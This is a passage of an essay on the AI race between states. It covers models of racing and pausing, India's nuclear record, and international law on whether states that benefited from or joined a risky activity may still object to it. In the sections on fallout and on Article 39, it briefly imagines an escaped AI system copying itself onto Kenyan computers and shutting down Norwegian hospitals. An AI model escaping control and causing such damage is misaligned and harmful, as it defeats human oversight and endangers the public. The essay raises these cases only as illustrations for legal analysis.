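The newcomer that is 0.2 behind could avoid this by binding itself, in a way the others believed, never to let its safety fall below 0.8. The leader could then choose 0.8 without fearing the newcomer, and the risk would go back to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their arithmetic.

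### When nobody can see who is ahead

Real developers know only roughly how far along their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1. On that scale, the largest possible difference in capability gives a team as much advantage as abandoning every precaution.

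| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

These are average risks of disaster over all possible draws. They rise with the number of teams even when everybody's capability is public, because a randomly chosen newcomer will sometimes land close to the leader. When capabilities are hidden, even a hopelessly weak newcomer has an effect, because the other teams can't tell that it is no threat. For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.4 against one unseen rival and 0.3 against two.

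An aspirant therefore has a reason to let others see how far behind it is. The United Arab Emirates has done this with its Falcon models, which anyone can download and test. A secret programme of the same size might alarm the leading states much more.

In every version of the model, however, the risk is lowest when no team knows anything about capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If skill matters much more than cutting corners (for example, when capabilities range from 0 to 4) and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a third team makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

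The model simplifies by assuming that the race happens once, that every team dislikes every other equally, and that only the winner's AI can do any damage. In reality, a trailing country could release a carelessly developed AI that helped someone build a biological weapon, even if three American companies had better ones. So a country that wants to race can be dangerous because of the AI it develops, even if its entry doesn't make the race itself riskier.

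### If the leaders stopped

The critic's objection is stronger if we imagine the leaders doing what bystanders ask. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race. A state that wins while racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In the older model, a disaster was at worst as bad as defeat by a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be many times worse and find that pausing can then be in each state's own interest.

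They describe four situations. Both states pause when both fear catastrophe enough, and both race when neither does. In between, there may be a situation where each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and another, which they call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races.

An example with invented values in their formulas shows how Subversion works. The leader is slightly ahead (0.2 on their scale), losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Uncertainty about the technology is 0.1, a value they use themselves. If both states pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of developing the technology first. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%, and the world faces an almost 6% risk of catastrophe. The laggard prefers to race, and would stop only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as winning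 was good. The leader still does better to pause, because racing too would add to the danger and improve its chance of winning too little to be worth it.

If the laggard is much further behind, at 1 on the same scale, it is still tempted to race, but its chance of winning is only about 1 in 5,000, so its ambitions do little harm. But a pause gives followers time to catch up, and a long one could turn a weak aspirant into a dangerous laggard. If a government asked the leaders to pause but meant to keep going itself, an American official could fairly refuse on the grounds that the pause might not make anyone safer.

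The model comes from a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The model has only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause, which would make the aspirants' intentions more important.

Those intentions may be better than the critic supposes. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the others will. A government in that position can truthfully say that it would race and that it wishes nobody did. To find out whether it objects only to losing, we would have to ask whether it would keep racing if everyone else stopped.

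### India and the bomb

India spent more than forty years objecting to other countries' nuclear weapons while gaining the ability to build its own. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on test explosions while governments negotiated a wider ban. India had an atomic energy programme at the time but no bomb.

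In 1968 India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred everyone else from getting any. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes, and Canada responded by ending its nuclear cooperation with India. In May 1998 India tested five more devices and declared itself a nuclear power. Jaswant Singh, who advised the prime minister and soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs*. He accused the established powers of "nuclear apartheid", with one rule for five countries and another for the rest. He argued that India could be secure only if everyone disarmed or if the same right to security applied to all.

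India's later tests don't seem to show that Nehru's 1954 appeal was insincere, or that it was just the complaint of a country that was losing. Nehru died ten years before the first Indian test, and nothing India did twenty years later made the fallout from Bikini less harmful. His appeal also covered every country, including any that might test in future.

Singh's complaint is harder to assess. He was right that the treaty treated countries unequally, and inequality is a good reason to object to a rule. If the five recognized nuclear powers had ended that inequality by disarming, Pakistanis would have been safer. Instead, India tested nuclear weapons and Pakistan followed 17 days later, leaving more than a billion people living in two hostile nuclear powers. India had a fair complaint against the United States and Russia, but that didn't justify endangering people in Lahore.

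States that want to join the AI race could make Singh's argument almost word for word. The Emirates could fairly ask why the plan by Scher and colleagues would put the two countries that created the danger in charge of the solution, but that complaint wouldn't entitle them to train whatever they like.

### A reciprocity test

India's record suggests a test for the critic's objection. A state that wants to race keeps its claim if it offers to follow the rule it asks the leaders to follow. Fritz and Miller describe hypocrisy as making an unjustified exception of oneself, and a government that makes this offer no longer does that. The offer can also repair an earlier fault. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* sets out the condition that people who share a fault may not blame others for it unless they have made adequate efforts to correct it.

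A government has to apply the same rule to its own companies as to foreign ones, though the rule may affect them differently. If every model above some level of capability must pass independent tests, a laboratory in Toronto that never reaches that level is following the rule. A government does not apply the same rule if it demands the tests for American models but exempts a promising local company because the company needs time to grow.

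An aspirant that fails the test may lose its standing to condemn the racers, and its case for asking them to slow down while it carries on. Leaders can fail the test too. If Washington asked other countries not to build dangerous models while American companies kept building them, those countries could answer as Singh did.

On paper, the signatories of the September 2026 Call hold themselves to the same standard as others, because the testing they ask for would also apply to their own companies. Iceland and Kenya have no frontier company to exempt, so there is nothing further to check in their case. There is more evidence about the signatories with their own AI programmes, and some of it reflects badly on them.

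The European Union already binds itself to some extent. Its AI Act requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models, French as well as American, to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, the German, French and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. They had German and French start-ups to protect. On Isserow's account, resisting other people's precautions can show a lack of commitment. Whether Germany still lacks commitment depends mainly on Merz, who wasn't chancellor then.

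Canada also wants mandatory testing for everyone but doesn't yet have it at home. Its government's AI bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, and its 2023 code of conduct for generative AI is voluntary. By contrast, Canada has agreed with Norway to explore building safe frontier models, though no model has resulted.

The Emirates would give up the most. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations used to train a model is six times its parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of word fragments it learned from. For the largest Falcon model of 2023, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion fragments, that gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is 10²⁴, so the Emirates would be promising not to repeat something they did three years ago. An offer to accept that limit would be convincing evidence of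 sincerity, unlike signing the Call, which sets no limits.

### Cheap promises

The best reason to doubt the offer is that most signatories give up almost nothing by making it. Someone without a car likewise gives up nothing by promising to obey the speed limit. Piovarchy's *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling* treats hypocritical blame as a false signal of commitment, and a promise about a distant future can also be a false signal.

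In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give up all their nuclear weapons by 2010, while countries able to build them, including India, would promise not to. The proposal easily passes the reciprocity test. But hardly anyone expected the nuclear powers to agree, and by most accounts Gandhi had authorised work on an Indian weapon by the end of the following year. He may have been sincere but unwilling to wait, though outsiders had no way to tell.

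States that want to race can make their offers of restraint more credible by acting before anyone else agrees. Canada could pass a testing law now. The United Arab Emirates could give the next Falcon model to foreign evaluators before release and publish their findings. Neither step would slow the leaders, but each would require the government to give up something that an insincere government would rather keep.

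The leaders can also easily find out whether an offer is sincere by accepting it. The nuclear powers partly did this once, in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and opened their treaty to everyone. India signed within days. It never got the complete ban that Nehru had asked for, and it later refused to sign one that came without a timetable for disarmament. But all its own tests, in 1974 and 1998, were underground, as the 1963 treaty allowed.

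## What international law does with a complainant that took part

France never signed the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and from 1966 to 1974 it carried out such tests at Mururoa, a Pacific atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. Australia said that fallout was landing on its territory, and France said the amount was negligible. In May 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to declare further tests unlawful and to order France to stop. But Australia had helped Britain test nuclear weapons in the 1950s, so the judges had to consider something close to the critic's charge against bystander states, that nobody may object to a danger after helping to produce one like it.

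### Judge Gros on Australia's past

André Gros, the court's French judge, thought that Australia's record ruled out its claim, and he set out that record in *Separate Opinion of Judge Gros*. Britain exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1952 in the Montebello Islands, off north-west Australia, with help from the Australian navy and air force. Britain held more tests on Australian soil in 1953 and 1956, and Australia's acting prime minister said that the fallout could not endanger anyone's health. In 1962 Australia let the United States use Christmas Island for more than 20 explosions. Australia's foreign minister said that if the Americans thought testing was necessary for the security of the free world, they "must be free to do so". Six years later Australia joined its two ANZUS allies in criticising tests by China and France.

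Gros drew three conclusions from this. First, by taking part for years, Australia had admitted that such tests were lawful. Second, it had treated the French tests as unwelcome but not illegal, because its diplomatic notes to France between 1963 and 1972 expressed only regret and concern. It first called the tests unlawful in January 1973, a month after Australians elected a Labor government that opposed nuclear weapons. Third, states are equal before the law, so a rule can't forbid France to do what Britain and the United States may do. He wrote that Australia had "disqualified itself by its conduct" because its claim rested on a double standard.

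Australia's lawyers answered that in the 1950s people hadn't grasped the danger of fallout. Gros replied that a United Nations scientific committee had been studying it since 1955, and that the tests before 1963 were still by far the largest source of contamination. Australia's own advisers had reported in 1967 that the French tests were unlikely to cause a significant hazard.

Gros was right that Australia had favoured its allies. But he held that a state remains bound by its conduct whatever a new government has promised its voters, whereas philosophers such as Todd would let a reformed critic object. Gros's position makes sense for treaties, which have to outlast the governments that sign them, but as a general rule about complaints it would make harmful practices very hard to outlaw. Britain shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic for more than two centuries before it began pressing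 other countries to give up the trade, and few people now think its past should have stopped it.

Under Gros's reasoning, a German hospital's use of an American model to read scans would not weaken Germany's complaint, because using the model isn't the conduct Germany would be complaining about. A closer parallel would be Norway suing China over reckless AI development while hosting chips for American companies in Narvik and telling Washington that it must be free to race. Neither Norway nor any other signatory of the Call has said anything like that. A government that did should expect an opponent to quote the statement in court.

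### What the court decided

None of the other judges in the majority based the decision on Australia's past. In December 1974 the International Court of Justice (1974) held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object. The French president and his ministers had said publicly several times that year that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. The court held that such statements can bind a state if it makes them publicly and means to be bound, even if nobody accepts them or offers anything in return. Australia wanted the tests to stop, and France had now promised to stop them. The court didn't decide whether the tests had been legal or whether Australia had been entitled to complain.

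Earlier in the case, in June 1973, the judges had ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the proceedings continued. Australia got this temporary protection despite having helped Britain test nuclear weapons for years, but France ignored the order and held two more series of tests.

Under the ruling on public promises, if an American president announced that no company would be allowed to release a frontier model without independent testing, and clearly meant to bind the country, other states might be able to hold the United States to that promise without a treaty. Statements by the chief executives of OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't bind the United States in this way.

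Four of the six dissenting judges answered Gros's point directly. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974) accepted that Australia's conduct before 1963 was relevant evidence of whether international custom, which changes as states change their practices and their views of what is lawful, had come to forbid the tests. But they thought that question needed a full hearing, at which Australia could argue that growing knowledge of fallout had changed the law, so its past conduct was no reason to dismiss the case without one. They also thought it made no difference if Australia had political motives for suing, because few disputes between states are free of them.

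This seems the better view. Gros used the same facts to argue both that the tests were lawful and that Australia couldn't ask whether they were. If the tests were lawful, Australia would have lost anyway. If they weren't, it's hard to see why Australia's earlier mistake should have let France go on unlawfully harming Australians.

The other two dissenters considered Australia's claims separately. Federico de Castro, in the full text published by the International Court of Justice, would have heard the complaint about fallout on Australian soil. He compared the fallout to smoke drifting onto a neighbour's land, which Roman law already let the neighbour complain about. He would not have heard the broader complaint that atmospheric testing was illegal everywhere, because he thought no state could sue on behalf of all the others. Barwick (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Garfield Barwick*,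 would have admitted the claims about fallout and about navigation on the high seas, and left the broader one for a later stage. He was Australia's chief justice, and Australia had appointed him to sit in the case.

### A right to weigh the risk

Barwick also explained an argument Australia called "decisional sovereignty". Radioactive material has good uses as well as bad ones, and Australia's policy was to admit it only when the benefit made up for any harm. Fallout from Mururoa reached Australia before anyone there could weigh its benefit against its harm. Australia said this violated its sovereignty by denying it that decision, whether or not the fallout made anyone ill.

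This is the nearest legal equivalent of a bystander's claim to a say, and it suggests that benefiting from AI need not weaken that claim. A country that lets in radioactive material for its hospitals is using its right to decide what enters, and it keeps the right to refuse fallout. Similarly, when Germany weighs the costs and benefits of a model and buys it, it makes the kind of decision that nobody let it make about the race.

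France objected that Australia was claiming a right to refuse any risk that brought it no adequate advantage. Such a right might cover every foreign power station and airport. Barwick thought Australia was claiming less, and the court never ruled on the point. Fallout is also physical matter that crosses a border, whereas the AI race puts nothing on Kenyan soil unless something goes wrong. An escaped AI system that copied itself onto Kenyan computers would be a closer match to fallout.

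### Clean hands

Gros supported his conclusion with a case from 1937, when the Netherlands sued Belgium over water from the river Meuse. The two countries had agreed in 1863 how much water each could draw for its canals. The Dutch complained about a Belgian lock that let extra water into a canal, although they had built a similar lock. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the present court, found it hard to see how they could complain about something they had done first.

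The American judge Manley Hudson agreed in a separate opinion. He thought that when two parties owe each other the same duty, one that is still breaking it shouldn't get a remedy against the other for a similar breach. He was borrowing the idea of clean hands from English and American courts, which may refuse some remedies to a claimant who has behaved badly over the matter in dispute.

The case supports the idea less than it seems to. *Strolling by the River Meuse*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the court found neither country had broken the treaty. The Dutch claim failed because the Belgian lock was lawful, so the judges never had to reject a valid claim because the claimant had also done wrong.

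A clearer example is the American judge Stephen Schwebel's dissent in a 1986 case. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the Contra rebels and mining its harbours, and won on most points. Schwebel thought Nicaragua's claims should fail because it had armed rebels in El Salvador and lied to the court about it, and he called its hands "odiously unclean". He also thought Nicaragua's intervention had provoked the American response it was complaining about. Even if the majority had adopted his argument, it would be difficult to use against Kenya, which has broken no law by buying software and did not provoke anyone to race.

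The United States used the idea again after Iran sued it in 2016. American courts had let victims of terrorism collect damages from the assets of Iranian state companies, and Iran said this violated a 1955 treaty between the two countries. The United States replied that Iran sponsored terrorism. Opinio Juris' *Resurrecting the Clean Hands Doctrine and Mapping its History at the ICJ* (2023) quotes the court's 2019 ruling that conduct "not beyond reproach" wouldn't be enough by itself to make the claim inadmissible. The court ruled similarly that year in India's case against Pakistan over an Indian man whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death.

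The 2019 ruling on Iran left open whether an accusation of unclean hands could be a defence when the court decided the substance of the case. In March 2023 the court rejected it at that stage too. The judges said they had always treated the argument with great caution and had never held that clean hands was part of customary law or a general principle of law. They also found too little connection between the wrongs the United States alleged and Iran's treaty claims.

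International law has no accepted general rule of "clean hands", which would bar a claim because of the claimant's own related wrongdoing, although the International Court of Justice has not ruled one out. Some arbitrators have refused to hear investors who obtained their investments by fraud, but in 2014 the tribunal that heard claims by shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos found no such general principle.

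Hudson's version would suit AI best if it ever became law. Suppose Canada and the United States signed a treaty requiring independent tests of frontier models, and both then let their companies skip the tests. Under his version, Canada could get no remedy until it enforced the tests at home. This comes very close to asking an aspirant state to follow the rule it demands of the leaders. It would give the United States no defence against a state such as Iceland, which has no frontier company.

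### Fifty years of a stable frontier

A state can lose an argument in court because it has benefited from the arrangement it disputes. The leading example concerns the temple of Preah Vihear. In 1904 Siam, now Thailand, agreed with France, which then ruled Cambodia, that part of their border would follow the line dividing two river basins. French officers drew a map that put the temple in Cambodia, although the dividing line would have put it in Siam. The Siamese government received the map in 1908, thanked the French and asked for more copies. When a Siamese prince visited the temple in 1930, the French official who received him was flying the French flag, and Siam didn't protest.

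After Cambodia became independent, Thailand sent guards to the temple, and Cambodia sued. In 1962 the International Court of Justice ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three, holding that Thailand had accepted the map. The Court added that even if this were in doubt, Thailand could no longer deny it, because for fifty years it had enjoyed the benefits of the 1904 treaty, "if only the benefit of a stable frontier". France, and later Cambodia, had relied on Thailand's acceptance.

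This is the best legal precedent for the objection from benefit, and an American official could fairly cite it. But the benefit and the burden in that case came from the same settlement. Thailand wanted to keep the stable border the treaty gave it while rejecting the part it disliked. Thailand had also dealt throughout with the state that relied on its silence, or with that state's successor.

Germany has no such settlement with the United States about AI, only contracts between its hospitals and American companies. Washington also can't say that it let the companies hurry because German purchases led it to think that Germany didn't mind. Percy Spender, who dissented in the temple case, thought a state's conduct could stop it from arguing something only if it had clearly told another state something and that state had relied on it. The reliance must also have harmed the other state or benefited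 the first. German firms may have gained from American AI, but their government never told anyone that it accepted the race.

A written bargain would change this. A "trusted partner" that accepted the risks of the race in return for early access, and kept that access for years, would be in much the same position as Thailand. Governments negotiating such deals would be wise to state in the text that they aren't giving up any claim about safety.

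### The articles on state responsibility

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, completed a text that contains most of the rules on what happens after one state wrongs another. It isn't a treaty, but courts treat much of it as a statement of customary law. Five of its articles bear on a complainant that has benefited from a wrong or taken part in it.

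| Article | Rule | Effect on the complainant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16: aid | A state that knowingly helps another to break the law is responsible for the help it gave. | It may owe something to the victims. |
| 20: consent | Valid consent makes an act lawful towards the state that gave it, within the limits of the consent. | It has no claim. |
| 39: contribution | Judges take account of an injured state's wilful or negligent share in its own injury. | It may get less compensation. |
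| 45: waiver and acquiescence | A state can give up a claim after the event, in words or by conduct. | It loses that claim. |
| 48: other states | Any state may object to the breach of a duty owed to the whole international community. | It can complain without having suffered special harm. |

Consent under Article 20 works much as it does for Simmons. According to the commission's commentary, consent must be clear and actually given, not merely presumed, and it must come from someone with the authority to give it. A hospital manager can't consent on Germany's behalf. Merz can, but at the G7 he asked only for access to models. Even if he had consented, that wouldn't have made anything lawful towards Kenya or removed the rights that Germans hold as individuals under human rights treaties.

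International law excuses constrained states less readily than most philosophers do. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. At the drafting conference, a group of mostly developing countries wanted to add economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would put far too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a declaration condemning such pressure. So a treaty in which Denmark gave up its objections to the race under threat of an invasion of Greenland would be void, but a similar treaty that Moldova signed under threat of tariffs or the loss of its cyber defences would probably stand.

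Waiver and acquiescence under Article 45 concern what a state does after the wrong. A government that settled its claims over an AI disaster for a fixed sum could not later claim more, and one that stayed silent about a known breach for decades might lose its claim. Like the Marshall Islands' defeat, this gives worried states a reason to object early and plainly.

Still, it is hard to show that a state has given up a claim. In 1989 the Pacific island of Nauru sued Australia over land that miners had stripped for phosphate before independence, when Australia, Britain and New Zealand governed the island together. Nauruans had received phosphate royalties, and their government had since bought the industry and continued mining. In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), the International Court of Justice found no clear and unequivocal waiver of Nauru's claim. It also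 rejected Australia's arguments that Nauru had waited too long and behaved inconsistently. Australia settled the case the next year for A$107 million.

Nauru is probably a better model for bystander states than Thailand. It had profited from the mining it complained about and had continued the mining itself, but it could still sue over the damage others had done. Its position was easier to defend because it claimed only for land mined before it took over the mining.

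Article 16, on aid, corresponds to the charge of complicity, but it's hard to apply to AI. It covers help given to a state that breaks the law, and companies are running most of the AI race. The American government's breach, if there is one, would probably be a failure to regulate them. Norway may help Microsoft by hosting its chips, but it's odd to say that this helps the American government fail to regulate. Under the commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to make the wrongful act easier, which would rule out most customers and shareholders.

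If a court nevertheless found the Netherlands responsible because ASML's machines had made a dangerous American programme possible, the Netherlands might owe something to Kenya. That wouldn't reduce what the United States owed Kenya. The English court refused damages to the injured ladder thief because he and the driver shared a plan. Article 16 contains no similar rule, so aid alone wouldn't cancel the Dutch claim against the Americans.

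Article 39 could reduce the compensation a state recovers. Suppose an escaped AI system shuts down Norwegian hospitals and causes €100 million of damage. If half of that damage occurred only because the health ministry ignored warnings to update its computers, the state responsible for the escape might owe about €50 million. Just having bought American software would not change that figure. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach after Arizona executed two German brothers in 1999 without telling them in time that they could ask their consulate for help. It found that the United States had broken the law, but it criticised Germany for bringing the case so late and said the delay would have mattered if Germany had asked for compensation.

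Finally, Article 48 answers de Castro's worry that no state can speak for the others. In 2022 the court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although no Gambian had suffered. The case could proceed because both states had joined the Genocide Convention, and AI has no comparable treaty. But if a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe is owed to everyone, Iceland could demand that the United States meet it, even if Germany, Norway and the Emirates had disqualified themselves.

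An injured state can also ask for what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology or a judge's declaration that the other state broke the law. This is the closest international law comes to a right to blame. The articles do not make it depend on whether the injured state is a hypocrite.

### Victims that also emit

Climate change raises the question of a complainant's own part in the harm more sharply than AI does, because every state emits greenhouse gases. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised the UN General Assembly that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so may have to end the breach, and may have to compensate injured states that can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between its failure and their losses.

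The opinion sets out no special rule for injured states that are also emitters. The judges held that the rules on responsibility don't vary with the category or status of the injured state, and that each injured state may hold each wrongdoer responsible separately. A rule that only states with no emissions could complain would have excluded every state. A large emitter still might not recover in full, since Article 39 might reduce its award if its own negligence had added to its losses. But the opinion doesn't support the idea that taking part in an activity bars a state from objecting to it.

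The court also held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies within its jurisdiction, which helps bystanders. If the same were true of AI, the United States couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing out that OpenAI isn't part of the government.

Kenya's emissions do the same kind of damage as those of the United States, though the amounts are very different. A Kenyan who uses an American AI model doesn't add to race risk in the same way. If a state's own emissions don't bar it from complaining about the climate, buying AI seems an even weaker reason to bar it from complaining about the race.

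### The duty that has to come first

All these rules assume that a racing state has broken a duty, which is far from certain. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden make the fullest case for such a duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law. Under that principle, governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting to prevent irreversible harm that an activity might cause. Human rights law already obliges states to protect the right to life, so on their reading states must regulate AI to reduce the risk that it will cause human extinction.

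Two steps in this argument are contested. Governments and scholars disagree about whether the precautionary principle is binding law or only a sensible approach, and about how much it requires of a state when the size of a risk is unknown. The right to life mainly protects people within a state's jurisdiction, and its reach abroad is disputed. The United States has long denied that the main treaty on civil and political rights binds it outside its territory, and China has signed that treaty but not ratified it. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says a state must also consider people abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably. A Kenyan threatened by an American AI system might qualify for this protection, but no court has said so.

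Bystanders could rely instead on the rule that a state may not let its territory be used to harm others. An arbitration between Canada and the United States applied this rule to a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. But the arbitrators required the harm to be serious and proven by clear and convincing evidence. Under the 2025 climate opinion, states must exercise diligence before harm occurs, but that opinion concerns the environment and rests on decades of agreed science. Researchers still disagree about whether the risk from AI is serious or negligible, so they can't yet offer a court a similar consensus.

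A customary rule is no easier to show. *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (Bishop, 1975) summarises the 1974 opinion of Judge Sture Petrén, who looked for states that could have tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but held back because they thought the law forbade it. He found too few, and China had recently exploded a very powerful bomb. He read the UN resolutions against testing as evidence of strong opinion, not of law. There is even less evidence today of states that could build superintelligence but refrain because they think it is illegal.

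This gap is a much bigger obstacle for bystanders than anything they have bought or hoped for. It affects them as well as the racers, because the duty that Druzin and his co-authors describe would apply to every state. Germany and Canada, for example, would have to regulate their own developers.

Even if the duty were clear, a bystander would struggle to get a hearing. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Most bystanders would therefore need a racer's consent to sue it. An advisory opinion needs no such consent. The General Assembly asked the court for an opinion on climate change in 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a small Pacific state, and it could likewise ask what states owe one another over AI. Advisory proceedings have no complainant,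 so the judges would have no complainant's conduct to examine.
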